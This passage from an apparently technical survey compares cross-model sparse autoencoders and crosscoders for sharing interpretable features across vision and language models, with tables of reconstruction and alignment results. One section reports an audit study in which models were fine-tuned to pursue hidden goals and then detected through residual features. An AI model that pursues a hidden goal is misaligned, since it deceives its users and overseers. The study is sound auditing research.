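SPARC needs more computation per step than a Universal SAE. With $M$ streams, SPARC encodes $M$ times and decodes $M^2$ times, while a Universal SAE encodes once and decodes $M$ times. For ten streams, SPARC decodes 100 times instead of 10. Training is still practical because researchers can compute the networks' activations once and store them. Training on three streams took under 25 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, and training on ten took about two hours.

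### What each part contributes

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC with 8,192 latents and $k = 64$ on photographs and captions from Open Images. The three streams were DINO, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder, with one activation for each whole image or caption. They then removed shared selection, cross-reconstruction or both, and trained a Universal SAE on the same data. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap of labels and the share of latents that were active in all three streams, in one or two of them, or in none:

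| Selection | Cross-reconstruction | Jaccard | All streams | One or two | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | yes | 0.80 | 84.4% | 0.0% | 15.6% |
| Shared | no | 0.73 | 98.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Separate | yes | 0.26 | 43.6% | 56.4% | 0.0% |
| Separate | no | 0.17 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Universal SAE | yes | 0.22 | 45.3% | 51.3% | 3.5% |

Shared selection has by far the largest effect on label overlap, although it may inflate the score by making the streams use the same latents. With separate selection, cross-reconstruction leaves many latents dead in some streams but not others. In the third row, 45% of latents never activated on captions, compared with 2% for DINO. The Universal SAE had a similar imbalance, with 39% dead for captions and 9% for DINO.

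Cross-reconstruction probably helps more than the first two rows suggest. The average includes all 8,192 latents, and the wide spread of scores in the full version suggests that dead latents count as zero. If they do, the live latents average about 0.95 with cross-reconstruction and 0.75 without it.

The two parts rank in the opposite order on a different test. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took an image's CLIP code, searched the DINO codes of the test images for the most similar one, and measured how often it belonged to the same image.

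| Selection | Cross-reconstruction | Same image found |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | yes | 35% |
| Shared | no | 8% |
| Separate | yes | 37% |
| Separate | no | 0% |

Cross-reconstruction alone does as well here as the full method. It seems to make whole codes comparable even when many individual latents do not correspond, while shared selection mostly helps individual latents correspond. So which part matters more depends on whether a researcher wants to search for images or interpret individual latents.

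Matching images with captions was much harder. Given an image from Open Images, the full method ranked the right caption first only 3.4% of the time, compared with 9.8% for CLIP's original activations. Many of the dataset's captions describe scenes in similar words, so a wrong caption can still be a good description. But the shared code does lose some of the detail that CLIP uses for this task.

### What the alignment costs

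Shared selection makes each stream use some of the other streams' latents, which leaves fewer for itself. Across several dictionary sizes and values of $k$, shared selection raised the self-reconstruction error by 0.03 to 0.06 and lowered the cross-reconstruction error by 0.044 to 0.156, where an error of 1 would be roughly as bad as having no code. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile. Giving cross-reconstruction more than equal weight did not help, because its error stopped falling while the self-reconstruction error kept rising.

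The R² scores for the main experiment show the same trade for CLIP but not for DINO:

| Method | CLIP images | CLIP text | DINO | Mean from another stream's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Separate selection | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.07 | −0.59 |
| Universal SAE | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

The first three columns are for a stream's own code. The mean of −0.59 comes almost entirely from one failure, a score of −4.49 for rebuilding DINO's activations from captions. The four scores for rebuilding CLIP's activations from another stream average 0.33.

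The comparison is probably unfair to Universal SAEs. Thasarathan and colleagues got an R² of 0.77 for DINOv2, compared with 0.11 in this comparison. They used patches instead of whole images, a higher initial learning rate and standardized activations, and any of these differences could matter. With the same number of passes through the data, each encoder in a Universal SAE also gets only a third as many updates as each encoder in SPARC.

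The R² scores may also be too high. In a test with ten networks, Universal SAEs explained 79% of the variance in the text encoder E5 whichever network the code came from, even when the code was computed from photographs. SPARC's codes for photographs explained only 32–40%. A reconstruction that is equally good from every source is probably almost the same for every input, so its R² should be close to zero. The calculation may not have subtracted the mean of each coordinate, which could explain the 79% score. If so, SPARC's scores would be inflated too, and its lead over Universal SAEs would be more reliable than the absolute values.

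Some networks are difficult to include. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on DINO, the ViT and Swin, the R² for Swin was −1.57 even from its own code. In the test with ten networks, Swin's R² rose to 0.45, but DINO's fell to 0.38, from 0.72 with three vision networks. Thasarathan and colleagues also found that their training became sensitive to its settings when they added more networks.

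Alignment also seems to make single latents slightly worse at predicting labels. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took 432 labels, such as object categories, and for each one trained probes, simple classifiers whose only input is whether one latent is active. They kept the best latent for each label and averaged the probes' losses. A lower loss is better, and guessing gives 0.693.

| Selection | Cross-reconstruction | CLIP images | CLIP text | DINO |
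|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | yes | 0.535 | 0.565 | 0.541 |
| Shared | no | 0.534 | 0.494 | 0.519 |
| Separate | yes | 0.499 | 0.536 | 0.517 |
| Separate | no | 0.524 | 0.490 | 0.527 |
| Universal SAE | yes | 0.637 | 0.647 | 0.649 |

The full version of SPARC has the highest loss of the four versions in every stream. The difference is largest for captions, perhaps because a latent that must represent both images and captions cannot capture their wording as closely.

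### Finding objects by text in a network that never saw text

DINO learned from images alone, so it offers no direct way to ask where the cat is in a picture. A shared code provides one. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. Compute the code of the image from DINO and the code of the word "cat" from CLIP's text encoder.
2. Take the dot product of the two codes, which is large if they share strongly active latents.
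3. Trace the dot product back through DINO to find which parts of the image contribute most to it.

The result is a heatmap over the image. They scored it by comparing the highlighted area with the object's true outline in photographs from the COCO collection, which they had not used for training. The score, called mIoU, divides the overlap of the two areas by the total area they cover and averages the results.

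| Method | mIoU |
|---|---|
| DETR, a network trained to detect objects | 0.305 |
| CLIP, original activations | 0.157 |
| DINO through SPARC | 0.143 |
| CLIP through SPARC | 0.138 |
| DINO through SPARC with separate selection | 0.129 |
| DINO through a Universal SAE | 0.100 |

DINO scores close to CLIP, which was trained on millions of captions. However, all the scores except DETR's are low, and separate selection scores only a little lower. The shared code also makes CLIP slightly worse at the task.

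The heatmaps mostly highlight the main object. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues entered "wall", "lamps" and "pillows" for a picture of a bedroom, the SPARC heatmaps highlighted the bed each time, while those from CLIP's original activations highlighted the right areas. SPARC's heatmaps for a cat's ears, eyes and nose were almost the same, and its heatmap for "grass" highlighted a dog. The code may not contain separate latents for such details, or the main object may account for most of the dot product. SPARC was trained on a single activation for the whole image, so patch-level training, as in Universal SAEs, might work better.

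One can also trace back the latents for a concept instead of using a dot product. One latent responded to cats in DINO's images, CLIP's images and CLIP's captions, and its heatmaps covered the cat in each picture and the word "cat" in the caption. This works less well for common categories. More than 500 latents qualified as "person" and nearly 300 as "car", and some of these were active even when the picture contained no person or car.

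### One set of indices or one dictionary?

In both methods, a latent has the same index in every network but a different decoder direction in each. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, object that this aligns only the indices. The concepts themselves remain in separate dictionaries, and a new network needs a new one. Their Gated Bottleneck SAE instead has one dictionary that all the networks use, plus a private dictionary for each network. It processes an activation as follows:

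1. Multiply the activation by a fixed random matrix, so that activations from all networks have 768 numbers.
2. Compute a TopK code with one encoder that serves all the networks. The code has 6,144 latents, at most 32 of them active.
3. Split the code into a shared part and a private part with a learned gate, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each latent.
4. Decode the shared part with the shared dictionary and the private part with the network's private dictionary, then add the results.

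In symbols,

$$\hat a_i = (z_i \odot g)\, D^{\text{sh}} + \big(z_i \odot (1 - g)\big)\, D_i^{\text{pr}}$$

where $z_i$ is the code from network $i$, $g$ is the gate and $\odot$ multiplies latent by latent. If a latent has a value of 2 and its gate is 0.9, it adds 1.8 times its shared direction and 0.2 times its private one. The gate is the same for all inputs and networks. A penalty of $g(1 - g)$ pushes it towards 0 or 1, so that most latents end up mainly shared or mainly private.

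The loss also includes the reconstruction error of the shared part alone. Without that term, the private dictionaries could do all the reconstruction. Another term, the alignment loss, compares two networks' shared codes for the same image patch by applying the Jaccard formula to activations instead of labels. If the normalized codes are $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$, their overlap is $0.5/1.5 \approx 0.33$, and the loss is one minus the overlap. The alignment loss also penalizes differences in strength on the latents that both networks use.

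Zhu and Luo tested the method on the ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2 and trained the earlier methods for comparison. The average R² scores were:

| Method | From the network's own code | From another network's code |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.71 | – |
| Universal SAE | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| SPARC | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gated Bottleneck SAE | 0.60 | – |
| Gated Bottleneck SAE, shared part only | 0.54 | – |

Here Universal SAEs reconstruct a network's own activations better than SPARC does, whereas Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found the opposite. SPARC is better at cross-reconstruction in both comparisons.

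Zhu and Luo compare their 0.54 with the 0.20 and 0.41 in the last column, but these measure different things. The shared dictionary scores 0.54 when each network supplies its own code. The other two numbers measure how well a code from one network rebuilds the activations of another, which Zhu and Luo do not report for their method.

A single dictionary can reconstruct several networks without representing any concept in common. Applying a fixed random matrix does not align the networks' coordinate systems, so "bus" might still point along $(1, 0)$ in one network and along $(0, 1)$ in another. A single shared direction halfway between them could recover only half of each activation's squared length, while two latents, one for each network, would reconstruct both activations perfectly. Both latents could have a gate of 1, so the R² of the shared part would be perfect even though the networks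 never used the same latent for buses.

*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) proves a similar point for images and text. If a dictionary has enough latents, reconstruction favours a separate latent for each direction, even when two directions represent the same concept. In the Gated Bottleneck SAE, only the alignment loss counteracts this. Zhu and Luo found that giving more weight to reconstruction from the shared part made it harder to find the same image across networks, while giving more weight to the alignment loss made reconstruction worse. This trade-off would be expected if the networks need different directions for the same concept.

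The search for the same image also suggests that alignment is limited. With four networks and 5,000 images, searching with the shared part of the code ranked the right image first about 3% of the time. Chance would be 0.02%, so the networks clearly have something in common.

The shared latents carry information that matters for recognizing objects. Zhu and Luo trained classifiers on the networks' activations, then replaced the activations with reconstructions. When they kept only the ten most important shared latents, the predicted category matched that of the full reconstruction in 62–88% of cases. When they removed those ten, it matched in 26–48%. A few shared latents are therefore enough to identify most objects, but they may not be the same few in each network.

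An earlier design makes it easier to test what is shared. *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026) also splits the codes of two vision networks into shared and unique parts, but gives each network its own decoder for both parts. It rebuilds one network's activation from the other's shared code, with or without the first network's own unique code, which directly shows how much of the shared part transfers. However, each network again has its own directions, which Zhu and Luo wanted to avoid.

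### Adding a network later

One advantage of a single dictionary would be that it works for networks it was not trained on. Zhu and Luo tried this with CLIP's image encoder. They froze the encoder, the gate and the shared dictionary, then replaced the random matrix with a trainable one and gave CLIP a private dictionary. After four or five passes through the data, R² was 0.83 in total and 0.48 to 0.50 for the shared part.

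The shared part did almost as well as it did for the original networks, which suggests that the dictionary is reusable. But the trainable matrix can rotate and stretch CLIP's activations to fit the existing directions, which the original networks could not do. The private dictionary also raises R² by more than 0.3 here, instead of 0.06.

The high total may partly reflect how Zhu and Luo define the error. For the original networks, the loss compares the reconstruction with the activation as transformed by the matrix. If the same is true for CLIP, training can lower the error by changing the target, for example by shrinking the parts of the activation that the dictionary cannot represent. Measuring R² on CLIP's original activations would show whether this affected the total.

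A trained map may still be the better way to give several networks one dictionary, because it can align their coordinate systems before the activations reach the autoencoder. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) gives each language model two maps, one into a common space and one out of it, and uses a single ordinary TopK autoencoder in that space for all the models.

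## Can language models with different tokenizers share one dictionary?

Paired activations are harder to get from language models than from image networks because each model's tokenizer splits text differently. Ognev and colleagues nonetheless trained one sparse code for four language models from different developers. Their method, SharedSAE, has to pair up tokens that don't match and prevent the model with the largest activations from determining which latents all the models use.

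### Pairing the tokens

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, pair tokens by growing windows of text. Suppose two models cut "Unbelievable scenes in 1989" as follows:

- Model A: Un | believable | scenes | in | 1989
- Model B: Unbel | iev | able | scenes | in | 198 | 9

The algorithm starts with each model's first token. "Un" and "Unbel" differ, so it adds the next token on the side with less text, which gives "Unbelievable" for model A. Model B now has less text, so the algorithm adds "iev" to get "Unbeliev", then "able" to get "Unbelievable". The two windows now match, so the algorithm closes them and moves on. "Scenes" and "in" match immediately, and "1989" matches once model B's window includes both "198" and "9".

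From each window, the algorithm keeps only the activation at the last token:

| Text of the window | Model A's activation comes from | Model B's activation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Unbelievable | believable | able |
| scenes | scenes | scenes |
| in | in | in |
| 1989 | 1989 | 9 |

At the end of a window, both models have read the same text, and the last token can use information from the earlier ones through attention. The activations at "Un", "Unbel", "iev" and "198" have no counterpart in the other model, so they are excluded. A latent for word fragments that only one tokenizer produces will therefore rarely appear in the training data.

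Ognev and colleagues extended the algorithm to any number of models by growing the window with the least text until the text in every window matches, ignoring case and spacing. They give up on a passage if a window exceeds 16 tokens. With four tokenizers, 93% of the windows contained a single token for every model, and the activations they kept covered 91–93% of each model's tokens.

Only 9 of about 11,500 passages failed to align completely. Seven of the failures involved Khmer, Hebrew or Lao, where some tokenizers split a single character into several tokens, and the other two involved 17-digit identifiers. Almost all the text was English, so failures would probably be more common in a multilingual collection. Jiralerspong and Bricken aligned about 99% of 1,000 texts for each of two pairs of models. Most of their failures were chat messages with emoji, unusual quotation marks or other special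 characters.

### Giving each model an equal vote

Like SPARC, SharedSAE adds up the models' scores to choose one set of latents for all of them. Because the models' activations differ so much in scale, it first divides each model's scores by their overall length:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right)$$

Here $a_m$ holds model $m$'s scores, with negative ones set to zero, and $I$ is the set of selected latents.

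Take two models, three latents and $k = 1$:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's scores | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Model B's scores | 0 | 600 | 800 |
| Plain sum | 3 | 604 | 800 |
| Model A's scores divided by 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Model B's scores divided by 1,000 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Normalized sum | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The plain sum selects latent 3, which model A does not use, while the normalized sum selects latent 2, which both models use. The normalization affects only the selection, so the codes keep their original sizes, $(0, 4, 0)$ for model A and $(0, 600, 0)$ for model B.

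Those sizes are a problem in cross-reconstruction because model B's decoder would add almost nothing if it received a 4 where it normally receives a 600. SharedSAE therefore multiplies the source's code by the ratio of the two models' score lengths, here $1{,}000 / 5 = 200$. The 4 becomes 800, which is the right order of magnitude, and training brings it closer to 600.

Training also has to make each encoder work on its own, because someone studying one model will not want to run three others. In half of the training steps, SharedSAE uses one randomly chosen model to select the latents for all the models. Ognev and colleagues call this vote-source dropout.

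### What breaks without each part

Ognev and colleagues tested these parts one at a time, using less data and fewer passes than in their main experiment:

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Add up the scores without normalizing them | Gemma's share of the vote rises from 25% to 93% |
| Never let one model select alone | Gemma's R² when it selects alone falls from 0.73 to 0.16 |
| Leave out the rescaling | R² from another model's code falls from 0.60 to −42 |
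| Leave out the cross-reconstruction loss | R² from another model's code falls from 0.60 to 0.04 |

The reconstruction score would hardly have revealed the first problem. Without normalization, Llama and OLMo had almost no influence on which latents were active, but average reconstruction relative to separate dictionaries fell only from 93.0% to 91.9%. Apparently, a decoder can reconstruct one model's activations fairly well from latents determined by another model.

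Without the cross-reconstruction loss (last row), the models reconstructed their own activations as well as with it, and the median correlation between their latents was still 0.70, compared with 0.87 in the full version. Shared selection alone therefore makes latents look fairly well aligned, even when one model's code is almost useless for reconstructing another's activations.

The rescaling uses the target model's scores, so it needs a substitute when only the source model is running. Using one learned scale per model instead lowered cross-reconstruction from 0.60 to 0.55, but this loss may have less effect on the model's behaviour. Ognev and colleagues decoded one model's code into another model and ran the rest of the second model on the result. With a fixed scale for each pair, this recovered 92–96% of the prediction quality lost when the mean activation replaces the real one. Rescaling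 every token separately changed the result by at most 1.5 percentage points.

### Four models in one dictionary

For the main experiment, Ognev and colleagues used Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They trained on 3.9 million aligned positions from educational web pages, with 32,768 latents, of which 128 were active at a time. They also trained the two earlier methods on the same data. The table shows the variance explained:

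| Method | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 | OLMo 2 | Gemma 3 | Mean | From another model's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.831 | – |
| SharedSAE, one model selects | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.821 | 0.803 | – |
| SharedSAE, all models select | 0.798 | 0.785 | 0.787 | 0.825 | 0.799 | 0.749 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.787 | 0.760 | 0.640 |
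| SPARC, all models select | 0.769 | 0.765 | 0.763 | 0.631 | 0.732 | 0.663 |
| SPARC, one model selects | 0.747 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.251 | 0.613 | – |

When each model selects its own latents, SharedSAE explains 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries do. When reconstructions replace the models' activations, SharedSAE recovers 95.7% of prediction quality, and separate dictionaries recover 96.3%.

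The shared code also does better than translating directly between models. A linear map from one model's activations to another's, fitted on 1.7 million positions, explained 61% of the variance on average, while a less fully trained SharedSAE explained 73%. Part of this advantage may come from the rescaling, which gives SharedSAE information about the target.

SharedSAE has as many parameters as four separate dictionaries, about 478 million, because every model still has its own encoder and decoder. Sharing reduces the number of descriptions needed, since one set of labels can serve all four models. Reconstruction quality does not show whether those labels fit all four.

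### Why SPARC loses its lead

Here the Universal SAE reconstructs better than SPARC on average (0.760 against 0.732), whereas SPARC did better in Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' experiments with images and captions.

Much of the difference probably comes from the length of training. After 8 passes through the data, SPARC led the Universal SAE by 0.702 to 0.604, but after 64 passes the Universal SAE was ahead. With four models, each Universal SAE encoder gets only about a quarter as many updates as a SPARC encoder, so comparing the two after a short training run favours SPARC.

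The rest comes from Gemma. Without Gemma, SPARC averages 0.766 and the Universal SAE 0.751. SPARC also remains better at reconstructing one model's activations from another's code. Gemma does not seem to have skewed the vote, since SPARC's inputs all had the same length in this experiment and each model's share of the vote was between 21% and 28%. But when latents were selected from one model's activations alone, Gemma used far fewer than the other models, with 7,719 compared with 31,097 for OLMo. SharedSAE failed in a similar way on Gemma when its training never included single-model selection, so the same omission may explain SPARC's result.

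Rescaling also raises SPARC's scores in the table. SPARC discards the size of each activation, so Ognev and colleagues scaled each reconstruction to the activation's true length. With one typical length per model instead, SPARC's mean score falls to 0.643.

Zhu and Luo also found this reversal in image networks, so it is not specific to language. SPARC has led in cross-reconstruction in all three comparisons.

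### How far the result extends

All four models are small, and the text is English. Ognev and colleagues also took activations from each model at only one depth, about 85% of the way through, where none of the four has huge outlying activations. Such outliers may be harder to avoid in larger models. Jiralerspong and Bricken worked with models of 8 to 20 billion parameters and found activations in Qwen up to ten times the typical length, especially at the first token. They excluded any activation more than twice the typical length from the training loss.

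In a smaller test at about half depth, SharedSAE explained 92–96% as much variance as separate dictionaries. Cross-reconstruction was slightly better than at 85% depth with the same training (0.65 against 0.60). The method therefore works in middle layers as well as late ones, but nobody has yet shown which depth is best for sharing.

### Adding a model to a finished dictionary

A shared dictionary saves more work if you can add models created after it was trained. SharedSAE adds a model by training a new encoder and decoder while keeping everything else fixed. In half of the training steps, the original models select the latents, so the new decoder has to learn a direction for each latent that matches how the original models already use it. In the other half, the new model selects the latents by itself.

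Ognev and colleagues first left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three and then added the fourth. Each addition took less than 50 minutes on one graphics processor. They then added three models to the full dictionary:

- Qwen3.5 2B, a hybrid in which three of every four blocks use linear attention, a cheaper alternative to the standard mechanism
- Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a version of one of the original models with further training to follow instructions
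- Hunyuan 1.8B, a standard transformer from another developer

| Added model | Share of the variance explained by its own dictionary |
|---|---|
| The four original models, each left out in turn | 98% on average |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 101% |
| Hunyuan 1.8B | 101% |

These percentages are somewhat too high because, for the four original models, the comparison uses separate dictionaries that were still improving. Compared with the fully trained ones, the added models keep 94–96%. The two results above 100% probably have the same cause, so they do not show that a borrowed dictionary is better than a model's own.

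Letting the new model select latents alone during training raised the variance explained by Qwen3.5's own selections from 35% to 78%. The result for Llama Instruct is less surprising than the one for Qwen3.5, because an instruction-trained model starts from the base model and usually differs from it much less than a separately trained model does.

### A common space before the dictionary

Adding a model to SharedSAE means training an encoder and a decoder with tens of thousands of latents each. *One Adapter Pair per Model* needs only two linear maps for each new model, one into a common space and one out of it. This space has 3,072 dimensions and is not sparse. The paper trains it on four models, using cross-reconstruction and a loss that pulls activations for the same text together. It then adds a fifth model by fitting maps that place its activations near the average of the other four models'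 activations in the common space. About 10,000 paired positions were enough to fit these maps.

When two models processed the same text, about 24 of their 32 active latents in the shared autoencoder were the same. This was also true of pairs that included OLMo 2 7B, which was added after the autoencoder was trained.

In Llama, the shared autoencoder raised the prediction loss by 0.27, three times as much as Llama's own autoencoder did. The paper reports that the shared autoencoder keeps 94–99% of the usefulness of separate ones, but this figure understates the harm to predictions because 0% on that scale is a model whose activation has been replaced by zeros, which ruins its predictions.

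The researchers also preselected the models. Before training, they fitted a linear map between each candidate and Llama 3.2 3B and checked how often the map could pick out the right text among 4,096. It succeeded at least 98% of the time for four candidates. The researchers excluded Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B, Yi 1.5 6B and Apertus 8B because it succeeded less than 5% of the time for them.

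The excluded models may still have the same features as the others. SharedSAE included a smaller Gemma 3 without difficulty, though with a separately trained encoder and at a later layer. A single linear map may fail because of outlier activations or a poor choice of layer. Still, the good results for this method apply only to models that pass the test.

### Borrowing labels from another model

With Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, no joint training is necessary. They start from a dictionary that already has labels, Gemma Scope's for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and look for its concepts in other models:

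1. Run the same 500,000 passages through both models. For each passage, keep the highest activation of every Gemma latent and of every neuron in the other model.
2. Fit a matrix that describes each neuron as a combination of Gemma's latents.
3. Choose a concept, such as chess, by giving its latents a value of 1 and all others 0.
4. Use the matrix to score every neuron by how well it fits the concept.

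Keeping one value per passage avoids having to match tokens, but it discards where in the passage a concept appears. If a passage mentions chess in one sentence and dreams in another, the data do not show which words activated which neuron.

The type of matrix makes a large difference. Puri and colleagues compared five methods and got the best results from orthogonal Procrustes, which can rotate or reflect a space but not stretch it. The test used 454 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that had reliable descriptions. For each neuron, they generated texts that fitted the description, computed the average Gemma code and translated it. With Procrustes, the right neuron nearly always ranked first, and the mean reciprocal rank was 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Linear regression scored 0.03, barely above the chance level of 0.015. Chance would be about 0.015 with 454 candidates, so the search apparently covered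 only these neurons, not the thousands of others in the layer.

Ranking passages was harder. Puri and colleagues ranked passages by the translated concept and checked how high the ones that activated a Gemma latent placed. The average precision was 0.36–0.49, compared with 0.05 by chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. The translation therefore finds the right region for a concept but does not reproduce the latent closely.

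The neuron scores can also be used as a steering direction. Puri and colleagues added them to Llama's activations during text generation, and a language model judged whether the text expressed the chosen concept. Steering at several layers at once achieved 85% of the possible increase in the judge's score, compared with 2% for random directions. These figures use the best steering strength for each concept, and the judge's score does not measure whether the text still makes sense.

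### Reading a new model through older ones

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) train one sparse code on a panel of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. To add a model, they fit only a decoder. The code still comes from the panel, so they have to run all four panel models on every text, and the new model's activations don't affect which latents are active. The decoder shows how much of the new model's activity can be predicted from concepts the panel already represents.

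They trained two such panels from five models. Each panel left out one model, either Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 7B, so the results show how each model fares as a member and as a later addition:

| Model | Variance explained as a member | Variance explained when added later | Rise in prediction loss as a member | Rise in prediction loss when added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
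| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

Wu and Che take the large rise in Qwen's loss as a sign that much of Qwen's activity lies outside what the panel represents. But Qwen's drop in variance explained is no larger than Mistral's. Both models also lose an advantage when they leave the panel, because a member's own activations help determine the code. Qwen has a few very large activations that are hard to reconstruct, and errors in reconstructing them could damage its predictions unusually badly.

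Ognev and colleagues compared this approach and a linear map with their own by trying all three on SharedSAE's frozen dictionary. The numbers again show the share of the variance that a model's own dictionary explains:

| What they trained for the new model | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 98% | 97% |
| Decoder only | 80% | 88% |
| Linear maps to and from Qwen3's activations | 69% | 67% |

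Among the linear maps, regression with a penalty on large weights reconstructed activations better than orthogonal Procrustes. Puri and colleagues found the reverse when searching for neurons, so the best map seems to depend on whether the goal is to reconstruct activations or find concepts.

A poor reconstruction is less of a problem for Wu and Che, because they also want to know what the panel misses. They subtract the reconstruction from the new model's activations and train a second sparse autoencoder on the remainder. To test this, they fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen to pursue hidden goals, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They ranked the latents by how much more active each was in answers that pursued the goal than in ordinary answers. A latent for the hidden goal came first in all six runs. For Mistral, the best latent for the goal ranked 12th in an ordinary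 sparse autoencoder and 9th in a dictionary trained jointly on two models.

In this test, Wu and Che already knew which prompts would bring out the hidden goal, and they trained the second autoencoder on the answers to those prompts. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would not know which prompts to use. The remainder also contains more than what is new, because the panel's code leaves 31–53% of the variance unexplained even for the panel's own members. A latent in the second autoencoder may therefore stand for something that all the models represent but the shared dictionary failed to capture.

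## How are shared features told apart from those only one model has?

When developers update a language model, a safety researcher may care more about the few new features than the many that stayed the same. The joint methods described so far found features specific to one model mostly as a by-product, such as the Universal SAE latents that were active almost only in DINOv2, or the private directions in a Gated Bottleneck SAE. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets researchers look for these features directly, in a kind of comparison called model diffing.

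### One code and two decoders

A crosscoder for models A and B computes a single code from both models' activations, $a^A$ and $a^B$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^A a^A + W_{\text{enc}}^B a^B + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each model $m$ has its own decoder, which rebuilds its activation as $\hat a^m = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^m + b^m$. In a Universal SAE or SPARC, a latent can have different values in different networks. Here it has one value for both, so any difference between the models has to appear in the decoder directions $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, whose lengths can change during training. The loss is

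$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert a^m - \hat a^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big)$$

The second term, the L1 penalty, keeps the code sparse, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's directions in the two models, rather than taking the length of both directions joined into one vector. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 in model A and 0.1 in model B. Removing it from model B lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, but lowers the joined vector's length only from 1.005 to 1. The sum therefore pushes short directions to zero much harder, which makes it easier to see which latents belong to only one model.

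To sort the latents, researchers compare the two lengths. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions fine-tuned for chat, using the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_i = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert\big)}\right)$$

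The score is 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, 1 if the base direction is zero and 0 if the chat direction is zero. The paper calls a latent shared if its score is between 0.4 and 0.6, chat-only if it is at least 0.9 and base-only if it is at most 0.1. A chat-only latent can still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead divide one length by the sum of both, which gives 0.83 for a latent at the 0.9 cutoff. Cutoffs from different papers are therefore not interchangeable.

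### The first comparison

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents separated clearly into those shared by both models, those exclusive to the base model and those exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Each exclusive group had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents. Some of the base model's exclusive latents activated on conversations in which an assistant behaves differently from how Anthropic trains Claude to behave, but most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning.

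Nearly all the shared latents had similar directions in the base and fine-tuned models. These directions can be compared because fine-tuning mostly preserves the base model's coordinate system. A few thousand shared latents had unrelated or even opposed directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but they did not test this.

### How the penalty creates false exclusives

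The three groups may not accurately reflect the models. Minder and colleagues showed that the L1 penalty can make a latent look exclusive to one model even when both represent its concept. This can happen in two ways.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty forces a useful decoder direction to zero. If a latent contributes an amount $c$ to the reconstruction of a concept with strength $s$, its part of the loss is $(s - c)^2 + \lambda c$, which is lowest at $c = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. The latent then contributes 0.5 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, so the relative norm difference is 1, although the true strengths would give 0.75. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

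In latent decoupling, the crosscoder stores one concept twice. Suppose both models represent jokes with a direction of length 1, and the latent has a value of 2:

| | Reconstruction | Penalty, divided by $\lambda$ | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | correct in both models | $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$ | 1 |
| One chat-only and one base-only latent | correct in both models | $2 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 4$ | 2 |

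The loss is the same whether a crosscoder learns one shared latent or a duplicate for each model, so training doesn't favor the shared latent. Duplicates can even use fewer latents. Suppose each model has a feature for jokes, and the two features are active on overlapping but different sets of texts. A dictionary that separated the shared cases from the exclusive ones would need three latents, one for the texts where both features are active and one for each model's additional texts. Two exclusive latents, one per model, achieve the same loss.

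In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were mostly active in different contexts, so not all of them were duplicates, and the two models sometimes seem to use the same direction in different situations.

### Two ratios for finding them

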